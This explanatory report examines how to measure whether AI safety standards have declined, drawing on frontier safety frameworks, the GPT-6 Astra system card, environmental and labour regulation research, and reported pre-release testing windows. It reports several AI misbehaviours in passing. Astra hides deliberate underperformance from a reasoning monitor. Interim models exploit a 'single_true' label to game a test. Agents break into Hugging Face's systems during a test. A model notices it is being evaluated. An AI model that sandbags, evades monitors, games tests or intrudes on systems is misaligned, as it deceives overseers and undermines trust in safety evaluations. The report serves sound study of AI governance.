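# Measuring whether AI safety standards have fallen over time

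## What it would mean for AI safety standards to fall

Critics of the AI industry say that competition between companies and between states is lowering the safety standards for powerful AI systems. The companies and some observers reply that estimates of the risk have changed, protective methods have improved, or safety has risen.

A safety standard is the level of caution that a company or government requires, either in a written rule or through regular practice. The standard falls when a change accepts more risk than before without new evidence that the old requirement was mistaken. A change based on new evidence about the risk, or on a method that protects at least as well, is a justified reassessment. The two can look the same from outside. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, accused four of them of "moving the goalposts" on earlier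 pledges to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Readers can see that the wording changed by comparing the old and new pledges, but they need other evidence to judge whether the change was justified.

### One release and its paperwork

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the AI model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. Its actions before the release illustrate the documents and tests that most attempts to measure safety standards rely on.

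A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published policy on how it will assess and respond to severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of them, the company names abilities that would worry it, which commonly include helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It promises to test its models for these abilities and to protect a model better against theft and misuse once it has them. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

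A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for cybersecurity, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Applying these conditions takes a good deal of judgment about what counts as "many" and "hardened".

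OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold. It announced on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and released it two days later with safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also writes the thresholds and runs most of the tests.

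Those tests are pre-release evaluations, which probe a model before the public can use it. Developers usually describe them in a system card, also called a model card, which sets out a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model tried to attack a widely used browser while experts supervised but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI also gave outside testers access to the model. One of them, the security company Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results differ somewhat, and OpenAI adopted the more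 cautious interpretation.

System cards also change after publication. OpenAI amended this one on three days in September 2026, correcting some health scores and rewriting parts of the section on the model's behavior. Anyone who builds a time series from system cards has to record which version they read.

### Where the record begins

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included internal and external testing before release. Eight more companies joined that September, the same month Anthropic published the first safety framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and METR reports that four more have since joined them. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published policies.

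The record covers little more than three years. For a company that published its first framework in 2025, the record may contain only two versions to compare.

The starting date of a series matters as much as its length. Companies made almost no public promises of this kind before 2023, so a series that begins in 2022 will show a steep rise. A fall is much easier to find in a series that begins in May 2024, just after a round of ambitious pledges, when few companies had yet had to give anything up to keep their promises. The result also depends on what is counted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes industry commitments as expanding, because twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe commitments as weakening, because they looked at what particular pledges require. Both can be right,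 since the number of frameworks can grow while individual promises in them weaken.

Companies continued to make public promises after 2024. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that six American companies signed a new voluntary accord with the White House on September 29, 2026. The signatories agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This accord would raise a count of public promises. The voluntary scheme for government review of new models, which companies and officials settled in August, would be harder to count because Washington has kept the rules private, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*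 (Nolan, 2026) reported.

### Rule, effort, practice and safety

"Standards are falling" can refer to at least four things. The first is the written rule, which is the text of a framework, law or pledge. The second is effort, which is the staff, time, money and computing power that go into safety. The third is practice, which is what a company does when a release is near, for instance whether it finishes its tests and how much it lets outsiders see. The fourth is the safety achieved, which is how unlikely the models are to cause serious harm once all safeguards are in place.

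A company's written safety rules, its compliance with them, its spending on safety, and how safe it actually is can each decline while the others hold or improve. A company can leave a rule unchanged but stop following it. It can also double its safety spending and still end up less safe if the danger from its models grows faster than its protections improve.

In the summer of 2026, for example, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards, the first signs appeared that Astra, a different OpenAI model, might reach Critical.

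Safety effort went up sharply. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI's written rules lagged behind its practice. The company was only beginning to rewrite a framework that mostly dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 revision had narrowed the framework by moving the risk of mass persuasion to other company policies, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It also did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of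 the new text. Much of what OpenAI did for Astra therefore went beyond what its framework spelled out, and a researcher who compared only framework texts would have missed it.

Practice was mixed. OpenAI began using software to monitor all of Astra's work and added behavioral tests that a model must pass before employees may use it. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had limited time with Astra and could not complete some of its planned tests of how well humans can monitor the model. Earlier in the year, the institute also could not properly check that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

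Test results for safety achieved moved in both directions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But Astra was much better at hiding its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures and fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra is also far better at breaking into computers, so any one failure could do more damage. There is no obvious way to combine these results into a single verdict on whether the newer model is safer.

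### What a good indicator needs

Safety measures fall into two broad types. Process indicators track what is done for safety, such as testing days, staff, commitments or disclosures. Outcome indicators track the results, such as incidents, harm or how a model behaves under test. Process indicators are closer to the idea of a standard, which is how much caution someone requires, but extensive safety work may not protect anyone. People ultimately care about outcomes, but these can improve through luck, and they can worsen even when a company has become more careful, because its models can now do more.

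Whichever type it is, an indicator has to measure what it is meant to measure, which can be hard to achieve. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how, with expert performance set at 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%. Astra is therefore below or above the expert level depending on whether the score is meant to measure what the model will do or what it may be able to do.

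An indicator must also stay comparable over time, and AI tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI has retired the two tests it once used to judge High capability in cybersecurity, because recent models get nearly everything right. It warns readers that they should generally not compare scores in older system cards with the newest ones, since the questions, grading and underlying policies keep changing. Instead, it runs an older model and a new one on the same test. The equivalent for companies or countries is a matched comparison, in which researchers follow the same ones over time and ask the same questions of each.

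Companies can also game a measure. If outsiders start to judge them by days of testing, they can stretch the same work over more days. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. In a small case during Astra's development, one test required the model to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without knowing how many there were. Some interim versions worked out the number from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired that test too.

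The last requirement is data on companies that do not volunteer it. Only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index completed its survey; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. If the less careful companies are the ones that do not respond, an average over the rest will make the industry look more careful than it is. If different companies respond each year, the average can change even though no company has changed its practices. The answers are also self-reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors with access to confidential information, so that the public need not depend on companies "grading their own homework". Until such audits are routine, most measurements of AI safety over time will depend on what companies choose to disclose.

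### A fall and a race

Even if a good indicator shows that safety standards have fallen, that would not by itself establish a race to the bottom, in which companies lower their standards because rivals have done so or are expected to. A company may cut back because it is short of money, its leadership has changed, or it has misread the evidence. Even a fall across the whole industry could have a common cause other than competition, such as a government that no longer pushes for higher standards. Evidence of a race must link a company's change to its rivals, through a stated reason, the order of events, or a contrast with a company that faced less competition.

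Some safety frameworks now explicitly let a developer's requirements depend on what its rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A rival's conduct could therefore lower OpenAI's standard, though the clause is not evidence that this has happened. If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, researchers will be able to date the change.

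Early in 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the company as saying it would delay such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The strength of the promise depends on where competitors stand, so it is better evidence of competitive pressure than a change in the rules alone would be. However, outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic believes about its lead.

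Industry leaders often name competition as a problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned of "race conditions" that could drive reckless decisions. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies said that development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed domestic and global competition among the obstacles, along with the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Any of these could keep standards low, and their effects are hard to separate. Executives also have a reason to prefer competition as the explanation, because it shifts blame to others.

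Competition can also favor higher standards. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app climbed to the top of Apple's download charts, which suggests that some customers will reward a company for keeping its safety commitments. Competition can also do harm without lowering standards, if it makes them rise more slowly than they otherwise would. A record of what companies did cannot show this harm without an estimate of what they would have done with less competition.

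## What research on environmental and labour rules shows about measuring decline

Long before AI companies had safety rules, economists and political scientists argued about whether states and countries relax their pollution and labour rules to attract factories, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. To find out, they needed to measure stringency, which is how demanding a rule is, taking into account its coverage, legal force and enforcement.

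Measuring a decline in the strictness of rules is difficult even with plenty of data. In *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, Brunel and Levinson (2016) reviewed the main approaches, mostly from the United States, and concluded that few come close to a single workable measure with a basis in theory. They attributed this to four conceptual problems, each of which can make rules look weaker or stronger than they are: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage.

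### Four ways to misread strictness

Environmental policy has many parts that need not move together, a problem known as multidimensionality. A government can tighten its limits on smoke while loosening those on waste water, so any single score depends on what the researcher includes and how much each part counts. Levinson (2001), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, compared five well-known ratings of US states, mostly from environmental organizations, with a measure of how much manufacturers spent on controlling pollution. The five ratings agreed fairly well with one another, but all five correlated negatively with the spending measure (between −0.19 and −0.37), so states with better ratings tended to be those where manufacturers spent less. The ratings included curbside recycling and the votes of a state's members of Congress on national bills, which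 have little to do with what a factory must pay. Someone who wanted to know whether state standards had fallen could have reached opposite answers depending on whether they used the ratings or the spending measure.

Simultaneity means that two variables affect each other. Strict rules may reduce pollution, but heavy pollution also leads governments to adopt strict rules. Levinson notes that Los Angeles had both the dirtiest air and the toughest emissions standards in the country. Someone comparing cities at one moment could therefore conclude that tough standards make the air worse.

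Levinson had a similar problem when testing whether high compliance costs deter foreign investors. Across states, foreign manufacturers appeared to invest more where compliance cost more. The pattern disappeared when Levinson looked at changes within each state from 1977 to 1994, which removes the effect of any fixed advantage, such as a good location, that might attract both industry and regulation. For the chemical industry, the pattern reversed, and a typical rise in a state's compliance costs was associated with about 6% less foreign investment.

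Industrial composition is the most important problem in measuring a decline. Researchers often divided what a state's manufacturers spent on pollution control by the value of what they produced. This ratio depends on both the state's rules and its mix of industries.

A hypothetical state has two industries, chemicals and electronics, that each produce $100 million worth of goods. The chemical makers spend 5% of that on pollution control and the electronics makers spend 1%, so together they spend 3% of output. If half the chemical production moves elsewhere, the average drops to 2.33%, although the rules are the same and every remaining firm spends what it did before. A researcher who had only the average would report that the state had relaxed its standards by more than a fifth.

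Levinson's index corrects for this by calculating what the state's manufacturers would spend if each industry spent at its national rate, and then dividing actual spending by that figure:

Index = actual spending ÷ sum over industries of (state output × national spending per dollar of output)

A value above 1 means that manufacturers in the state spend more than the same industries do nationally. Suppose chemical makers across the country spend 4% and electronics makers 0.8%. The table shows the imaginary state at the start, after half its chemical production has left, and in a separate case where chemical production doubles while looser state rules cut chemical makers' spending to 4%.

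| Case | Output | Actual spending | Spending per $100 of output | Expected spending at national rates | Levinson's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $200m | $6.0m | $3.00 | $4.8m | 1.25 |
| Half of chemical production leaves, same rules | $150m | $3.5m | $2.33 | $2.8m | 1.25 |
| Chemical production doubles, looser rules | $300m | $9.0m | $3.00 | $8.8m | 1.02 |

The simple average falls in the case where the rules didn't change and stays the same in the case where the state loosened them. The index is exactly right in both cases, but only because the imaginary state starts out 25% above the national rate in both industries. If the state were strict only with chemical makers, the index would fall from 1.21 to 1.18 as they left, which is still a much smaller error than the simple average's.

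The correction made a large difference with real data. Levinson used a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers that ran from 1977 to 1994, with one year missing. New Jersey ranked 20th for average spending, but 34th after the adjustment for its many polluting industries. Oregon, with cleaner industries, rose from 24th to 12th. The correction was incomplete because the survey's published figures use broad categories. Pulp and paper, for instance, includes both pulp mills, which are among the worst polluters, and workshops that assemble envelopes.

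Capital vintage is the age of plants and equipment. Many states impose stricter standards on new sources of pollution than on existing ones, so a state with new factories will have higher costs than a state with old factories and identical rules. As the factories age, the state's average costs can fall relative to those of states that are still building. Levinson's index does not adjust for this, though an earlier study of individual plants found only a small and statistically insignificant difference for new ones.

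Levinson's index is also limited because it compares each state with the national average for the same year. If every state halved its requirements at once, every state's index would stay the same. The index can show that Florida went from the 4th most costly state in 1977 to the 25th in 1991, but not whether the country as a whole became more or less strict. Any score that ranks companies or governments against one another has the same limitation, which matters for detecting a race to the bottom because all of them might lower their standards together.

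Levinson found that states were becoming more alike. The index's coefficient of variation, a measure of how widely the states differ, fell from 0.44 in 1977 to 0.29 in 1994. A race to the bottom would draw states together, but so would federal pressure on lagging states. Changes in a single state's rank can also mislead. Rhode Island jumped from 42nd in 1986 to 4th in 1988, which Levinson attributes to sampling error or the state's small size rather than to any change in policy.

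### Scoring the rules themselves

Another approach is to score the policies rather than measure what firms spend. The best-known example is the Environmental Policy Stringency index of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries* (Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) extended the index to 40 countries and 13 policy instruments for the years 1990 to 2020.

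Kruse and colleagues first scored each policy instrument from zero, for no policy, to six. For most instruments, a six means the value is in the top tenth observed across all countries and years, and the scores below it are evenly spaced. A tax on carbon dioxide, for example, gains one point for about every $10 per tonne and reaches six above $50. They then sorted the instruments into three groups, each worth a third of the total: taxes and tradable permits, legal limits on emissions, and support for clean technology. Because the groups differ in size, individual instruments have oddly uneven weights, with public spending on clean-energy research making up 16.5% of the index and a carbon tax only 5.5%. About 15% of the data was missing, and they filled the gaps using set rules, often by assuming that a policy had not changed since the previous year.

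The average score for the OECD countries in the index rose from 0.69 in 1990 to 1.30 in 2000, 2.78 in 2010 and 3.09 in 2020. Every country scored higher in 2020 than in 2000. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring countries widened over that period, which would be unexpected if competition were pushing all countries toward the lowest level.

Growth slowed, however, from 8% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% a year in the 2010s. Kruse and colleagues traced this largely to technology support, whose score fell from 2.57 to 2.32 over the second decade while the other two groups continued to rise. Part of that fall may reflect an improvement. Several governments switched from guaranteeing wind and solar producers a fixed price to holding auctions in which producers compete to offer the lowest one. An auction can obtain the same clean power for less money, but the index measures support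 by its price, so the switch can lower the score. The total score therefore cannot distinguish a lowered standard from a justified reassessment.

The index can also change when policy has not. It scores carbon trading by the price of a permit, which may fall in a recession because factories produce less. The index can also miss real changes at the top of its scale. By 2020 the average score for emissions limits was 5.07 out of six, so many countries had little room to score higher even if they tightened their limits further.

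Nachtigall, Lutz and colleagues (2024) have since built a larger database of climate policies in *The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework*. By this measure, climate action grew by only 1% in 2024, which the OECD described as continuing a slowdown since 2021. Standards were still rising, though, so the slowdown may be bad for the climate without being evidence of a race to the bottom.

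These scores also depend heavily on the written rule. The OECD index, for example, records the legal limit for a large new coal-fired power plant but not how often anyone inspects the plant, so a government could dismiss half its inspectors and keep the same score. The index's carbon tax score uses the tax rate and leaves out exemptions.

### Testing for a response to rivals

A fall in standards is not yet a race, and political scientists developed a separate test for whether governments react to one another. In its simplest form, they estimate an equation such as:

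Own enforcement = *a* + *b* × average enforcement among competitors + other factors

If *b* is above zero, a state tends to enforce more when its competitors do and less when they do less. But *b* would also be above zero in a race to the top. To find a race to the bottom, researchers have to estimate responses to stricter and laxer competitors separately. Suppose a state inspects 100 plants a year. In a race to the bottom, it will cut back toward 80 if similar states inspect 80. If they inspect 120, it will face no pressure to catch up and will stay at 100.

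Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, ran this test on US states, which carry out much of the enforcement of federal pollution law. The study used annual data on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. It found clear evidence that states respond to the states they compete with for investment, but not in the lopsided way that a race to the bottom requires.

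Konisky's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2007), added a survey of state regulators. Some states weakened their enforcement under economic competition and others strengthened it, so an average over all states would conceal both responses. Konisky reconciled the two results by identifying factors that make particular states more susceptible to racing.

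Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, reached a different result for the same country. The study examined the enforcement of surface mining rules and found that states adjusted to regional competitors when their own enforcement was stricter, as the theory predicts. The results may differ because Woods studied a single industry. Mining companies in neighboring states often sell much the same product, so a small difference in cost could matter more than it does across all manufacturing.

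Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, later studied legislation rather than enforcement. Many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies from setting standards above the federal minimum. Woods compared when states adopted these laws and how much the laws covered, and found that two forms of economic competition between states drove their spread. Such laws are unusually easy to measure because each has a date and a known scope and removes the option of a higher standard. But such a law does not lower standards in a state that was already at the minimum, so the number of laws is a poor measure of how much protection was lost.

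Studies of labor standards have found more signs of downward pressure. In *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) applied a similar method to 135 countries over 17 years. They found that each country's standards moved with those of other countries, so cuts elsewhere went with cuts at home. The link was clearer in labor practices, meaning how governments enforced workers' rights, than in labor laws.

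That difference makes sense politically. Repealing a law is a public act that unions and trading partners will notice. A government can save employers the same money by inspecting fewer workplaces, which attracts much less attention. If countries do behave this way, a researcher who compares only legal texts will find stability where protection is getting worse. However, the positive link in the main result also implies that improvements abroad go with improvements at home. The result is therefore stronger evidence that countries influence one another than that this influence is mainly downward.

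Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top*, studied collective labor rights, such as the right to bargain as a group. They found that trade competition pushed these rights down, but that a country's domestic institutions and its neighbors' labor rights were also important.

Labour standards have many dimensions, which makes them hard to measure in both labour studies. Janz and Messerschmidt point out that researchers have lacked good international data on anything beyond collective rights and have often used these as a proxy for labour standards in general. Davies and Vadlamannati acknowledged that a country's true policy includes things they could not observe, such as working conditions. Unions might gain rights while factories become more dangerous, or lose rights while factories become safer, and an index of bargaining rights would miss the change in safety.

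### When competition raises standards

Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in 1995. In the standard example, repeated by the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2012), California set high fuel-efficiency standards. Car makers adjusted their production to meet them because the state's market was too large to give up, and this raised efficiency elsewhere too.

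Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash looked for the same effect in labor rights. They found that a country's overall openness to trade mattered less than the labor rights of the countries it traded with. Workers' rights improved in countries that exported more to places with high standards. This can be consistent with Mosley and Uno's result, since the same exporter may face pressure from rival producers to cut costs and pressure from its customers to treat workers well. Which pressure is greater will depend on the customers, so the overall amount of competition is too crude a variable for a study of standards.

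In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labor, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They identified two conditions for a regulatory race: firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. They concluded that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the pollution haven effect* examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most, so regulation did shift some business abroad. But for the average industry, this shift accounted for only 10% of the total growth in trade. A government that loosened its rules to win back factories would therefore address a fairly small part of the problem.

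Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conclusion is a strong reason to doubt that races to the bottom are common. It is weaker evidence against a race in a particular industry, because the conditions for one might hold there even if they seldom hold elsewhere.

### Using these methods on AI

The two conditions apply fairly easily to AI companies as well as governments. Customers or investors would have to leave a cautious company for a less cautious rival, and companies would have to set their safety rules with this in mind. OpenAI's framework already partly meets the second condition on paper, because it has a clause on rivals' safeguards. Whether the first condition holds is less certain. A business customer can switch AI models far more easily than a manufacturer can move a chemical plant, which should make the pressure stronger. But customers may prefer the more careful company, as some apparently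 did when Anthropic refused the military's terms.

The findings on enforcement apply directly to AI companies, where enforcement means carrying out the tests a company's framework promises and holding back a release when the framework requires it. If companies behave like the governments in Davies and Vadlamannati's sample, their practice may slip well before they edit their frameworks. For instance, no written rule had to change when the UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time to finish its planned tests of GPT-6 Astra. A study of AI standards should therefore keep separate records of what companies promise and what they do.

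An average can be distorted by a change in the set of companies it covers, or by a change in the mix of models within one company. Suppose a company tests its flagship model for 60 days and a small model for 10, for an average of 35 days. The next year it releases one flagship and four small models and tests each type for as long as before. The average falls to 20 days. Comparing flagship with flagship and small model with small model would show no change.

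Konisky's test for a response to rivals is much harder to apply to AI companies because there is far less data. Fifty states over 16 years provide up to 800 observations, and 135 countries over 17 years provide nearly 2,300. AI companies would provide a few dozen at most, since METR had found twelve published safety frameworks by December 2025, some less than a year old. Splitting these observations by whether rivals were stricter or laxer would leave very few in each group.

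A longer record would not entirely solve this. Each US state competes for investment with a somewhat different set of other states, so in any one year a researcher can compare a state whose competitors loosened their enforcement with one whose competitors did not. The leading AI companies nearly all compete with one another, so in a given year they face almost the same rivals. If all of them cut their testing, they may be copying each other or reacting to the same event, such as a change of government, and the regression can hardly distinguish between these explanations. For now, the order in which companies acted and the reasons they gave will probably be more informative than any estimate of *b*.

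The hazard also changes much faster in AI. A given limit on sulfur dioxide from a coal plant allows the same concentration of gas in 2020 as in 1990, so it makes sense to track the limit over thirty years. In an earlier version of their review, *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, Brunel and Levinson proposed a measure based on emissions data that researchers could build separately for each pollutant. AI safety has no unit as stable as a tonne of sulfur dioxide. Two weeks of testing may be more than enough for one model and far too little for its successor a year later.

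Levinson could adjust for dirty industries because the same industries operated in many states, which showed how much each one normally spent. AI researchers would similarly need to know how much protection models of a given capability usually receive. The most capable model of its time may have no other model to compare it with. OpenAI, for instance, had no earlier Critical model of its own to compare with Astra.

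## Reported time and access for testing before release

The number of days a company spends testing a model before release seems like a simple measure of caution, and people who do the testing say it has fallen sharply. The Financial Times published their account in April 2025 in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's models said it had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to assess them, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the article. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One person said that dangerous abilities came to light two months into that work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety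 processes (again)*.

The same people said that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests can involve training a model further on specialist data to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources blamed OpenAI's desire for faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

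OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, so it could spend less time on testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the extra training for the special tests, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

A second report, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), cited some testers who said they had far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, so they could not run large tests before release.

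These accounts come from people with direct knowledge, but they are hard to turn into a time series. Testers unhappy with a change have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, and confidentiality agreements may keep others quiet. Axios did not say which models or companies its testers meant. The starting point is also uncertain, because "up to six months" is the longest time anyone had with GPT-4, not the usual time.

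Not every outside group had generous access in 2023. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 early that year but then seemed to have no special access to new models, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

### Published testing windows

Companies and testers have also published figures for particular models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these figures up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table combines that list with METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It is incomplete because many companies let outsiders test a model without disclosing how long they had.

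| Model and release | Outside tester | Stated window | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Google's technical report, via miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | OpenAI's system card, via miclchen |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | METR's report, via miclchen |
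| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | METR's report, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI's system card and METR's report, via miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch | Anthropic's system card, via miclchen |
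| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic's system card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | OpenAI's system card, via miclchen |

Comparing testing windows for the same evaluator and developer over time produces different results for different pairs. METR's windows with OpenAI grew from between 6 and 12 days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then shrank to two weeks for a smaller release. These figures do not support a steady fall over that period. The UK institute's windows with Anthropic went from about a week to three working days in less than five months, which offers some support for a steady fall, though it is based on only three observations.

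The entry for o3 provides a partial check on the Financial Times, whose sources were complaining about that generation of models. METR had two to three weeks, more than the "just days" the Financial Times reported. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI gave other testers less time. METR seems to have considered the window short, since it wrote that it had done the work in "only three weeks".

For GPT-4o, two accounts conflict more directly. Outside experts began testing in early March 2024, more than two months before the release, and continued into late June. But OpenAI's own safety team reportedly had little time to test the model, and according to Windows Central, the company sent launch party invitations before the team had run its tests. A researcher would record a long or a rushed testing period depending on which group of testers they counted.

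Most of the recent testing periods are also shorter than European guidance recommends. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and severe risks. Among the later models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received it four weeks before release but spent three weeks testing it.

### What a number of days leaves out

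The start and end of a test are often unclear. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, supports several counts of how long the test took. On November 4, 2025, METR received an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training was complete. On November 7, it received another, which OpenAI later confirmed as final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on November 14.

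METR describes this as a two-week evaluation. But according to its log, it had ten days between first access and the preliminary report, seven days with the final version, and two days after the warning about the bug. It collected the published report's main results after that warning. Few other testers publish such a log, so most of the testing windows in the table could have similar unreported differences.

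Testing early versions is also a problem because the released model may behave differently. The American and British government testing institutes warned in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 that an updated version might yield different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). According to The Decoder, a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Testers can sometimes confirm that early findings still apply. Anthropic reports that the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later agreed that its conclusions appeared to represent the final model too.

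How much a model improves on its predecessor also matters, because two weeks of testing for a small improvement may be as careful as three weeks for a larger one. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. METR estimated that it could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

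Companies now also release models more often. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critic objected that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after six months of testing, and now releases six a year after one month each. It has cut the testing per release by five-sixths but does as much testing per year as before. Whether it has become less careful depends on how much each model differs from the last.

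Extra days of testing may not produce useful evidence. Apollo Research, another outside testing group, received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release, so it nominally had far longer than the UK institute's three days. It found no extreme misbehavior, but the model often said that it might be in a test, so its good behavior was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Apollo expected that better experiments would take a significant amount of time and gave no formal assessment. The institute did produce results, but it also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognized the tests.

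### How a shorter test can find more

OpenAI's argument about automation can be right in principle. The following example is illustrative and uses invented numbers. Suppose a model has one dangerous flaw, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day that they look. The chance that they find it before the release is

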